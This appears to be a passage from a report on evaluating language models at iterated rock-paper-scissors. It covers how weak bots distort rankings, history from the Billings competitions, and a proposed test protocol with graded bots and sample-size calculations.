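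A player can also learn a fixed set of particular opponents instead of learning how to find patterns. One program earned about 220 points a match after training against all 43 bots. When the researchers trained it on 33 bots and tested it on the other 10, it earned only 120 to 130. The bots' code is public, so a language model may also have seen it in training.

### How weak bots change the ranking

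In Billings's competitions, the entries played one another and a set of deliberately exploitable "dummy bots" (Billings, 2000). In messages to entrants (*RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings, 1999), Billings distinguished optimal play, which can't lose on average, from maximal play, which takes risks to exploit weaknesses. Billings barred uniform random players and told entrants that such a player would finish in the middle anyway.

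How much a player gains from weak bots depends on how many the population contains. The six lowest-ranked bots in the population of Lanctot and colleagues include always-rock, ROTATEBOT and the counter-last bot. If those six were removed and the models played exactly as before, the smallest Chinchilla model's average score would fall from 110 to −13, ranking it below uniform random play, and the largest model's would fall from 201 to 79.

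Billings announced two formats for this reason. A round robin that counted the size of every win would reward the program that best exploited weak opponents. An elimination format would remove the lowest finishers until only strong programs remained, then reward the program that beat those, even narrowly. *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* (Bédard-Couture and Kharma, 2019) describes two published rankings, one by total score and one by matches won, where a match score within 50 points of zero counted as a tie. Two uniform random players would finish outside that range about 5% of the time.

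The best programs did not keep their rankings from one year to the next. According to the ICGA, an association for computer games, Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first competition and came third in the second. Both the entrants and the level of play had changed.

Random equilibrium play can be exploited if an opponent can predict its random numbers. A program called Nostradamus inferred how the tournament software generated random numbers and won every round against the random player. Billings congratulated the program's author but kept Nostradamus out of the competition.

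### A protocol

An evaluation can avoid most of these problems by testing each ability against opponents chosen for that purpose. For exploitation, it could use rock-paper-scissors bots graded by how much they remember:

| What the bot remembers | Example of a rule | Best reply earns per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rock 20%, paper 20%, scissors 60% | 0.40 |
| Its own last move | Cycle through rock, paper, scissors | 0.85 |
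| The player's last move | Play the move that beats it | 0.85 |
| Both players' last moves | Repeat after a win, upgrade after a loss, downgrade after a tie | 0.85 |
| The player's last two moves | If they were the same, beat that move; otherwise copy the last one | 0.85 |
| The whole match | Beat the player's most frequent move | 0.85 |

Every bot except the first breaks its rule in 10% of rounds and chooses one of the other two moves at random. A player who knows the rule wins 90% of rounds, ties 5% and loses 5%. The random moves also put a player out of sync with the bot if it has matched the bot's cycle by accident.

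The rest of the protocol would be as follows:

1. Play matches of 100 rounds, so that a model sees each of the nine possible pairs of its own last two moves about 11 times if they are equally common. Score the second half separately, because the first half includes the time needed to learn.
2. Include an equilibrium bot with a secure source of random numbers. If a model's average against it is clearly different from zero, look for an error in the software.
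3. Repeat everything with the names of the moves switched and with changed payoffs. The renamed game exposes habits that happen to beat a bot. In the re-priced game, the equilibrium bot must switch to the new equilibrium mix, and the best replies need recalculating.
4. In separate matches, describe the bot's rule in the prompt. A model that does well only with the description has trouble finding the rule, and one that does badly even with it has trouble choosing or playing the reply.
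5. Estimate exploitability with a trained predictor, several strong competition bots and a copy of the model that tries to predict the original. Report the highest average from new matches, as a lower bound, next to the figure for a uniform random player.
6. Test the prisoner's dilemma separately, with an uncertain end and opponents that include true tit-for-tat and constant defection. Report points relative to the best reply, and the total that two copies earn together. Ignore who outscored whom.
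7. Count invalid and empty answers, publish their number and never replace them with a default move.

Evaluators should choose the number of matches based on the precision they want. A 95% margin of error of *m* points requires about (1.96 × standard deviation / *m*)² matches. The score from uniform random play over 24 rounds has a standard deviation of 4, so a margin of 2 points takes 16 matches. Georgousis and colleagues ran five matches of Claude 3.7 Sonnet against the pattern bot, and the model's scores had a standard deviation of 12.5. A margin of 2 points would have taken about 150 matches.

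Twenty matches of 100 rounds are enough for a player whose results vary only by chance. The margin of error is then about 0.04 points a round, or 4 percentage points of the available gain against most of the bots in the table and 9 against the first. But a model that finds the bot's rule in half of its matches and earns nothing in the rest would average 50% of the available gain, with a margin of about 22 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 10 percentage points would take nearly 100 matches. The evaluator should also publish the individual scores, because the average would not describe any of the matches well.

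The exploitation test takes 42,000 moves per model, because each model plays 20 matches against each of six bots and the equilibrium bot in each of three versions of the game. That is less than half of the 90,000 rounds that Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues ran for each of their models.
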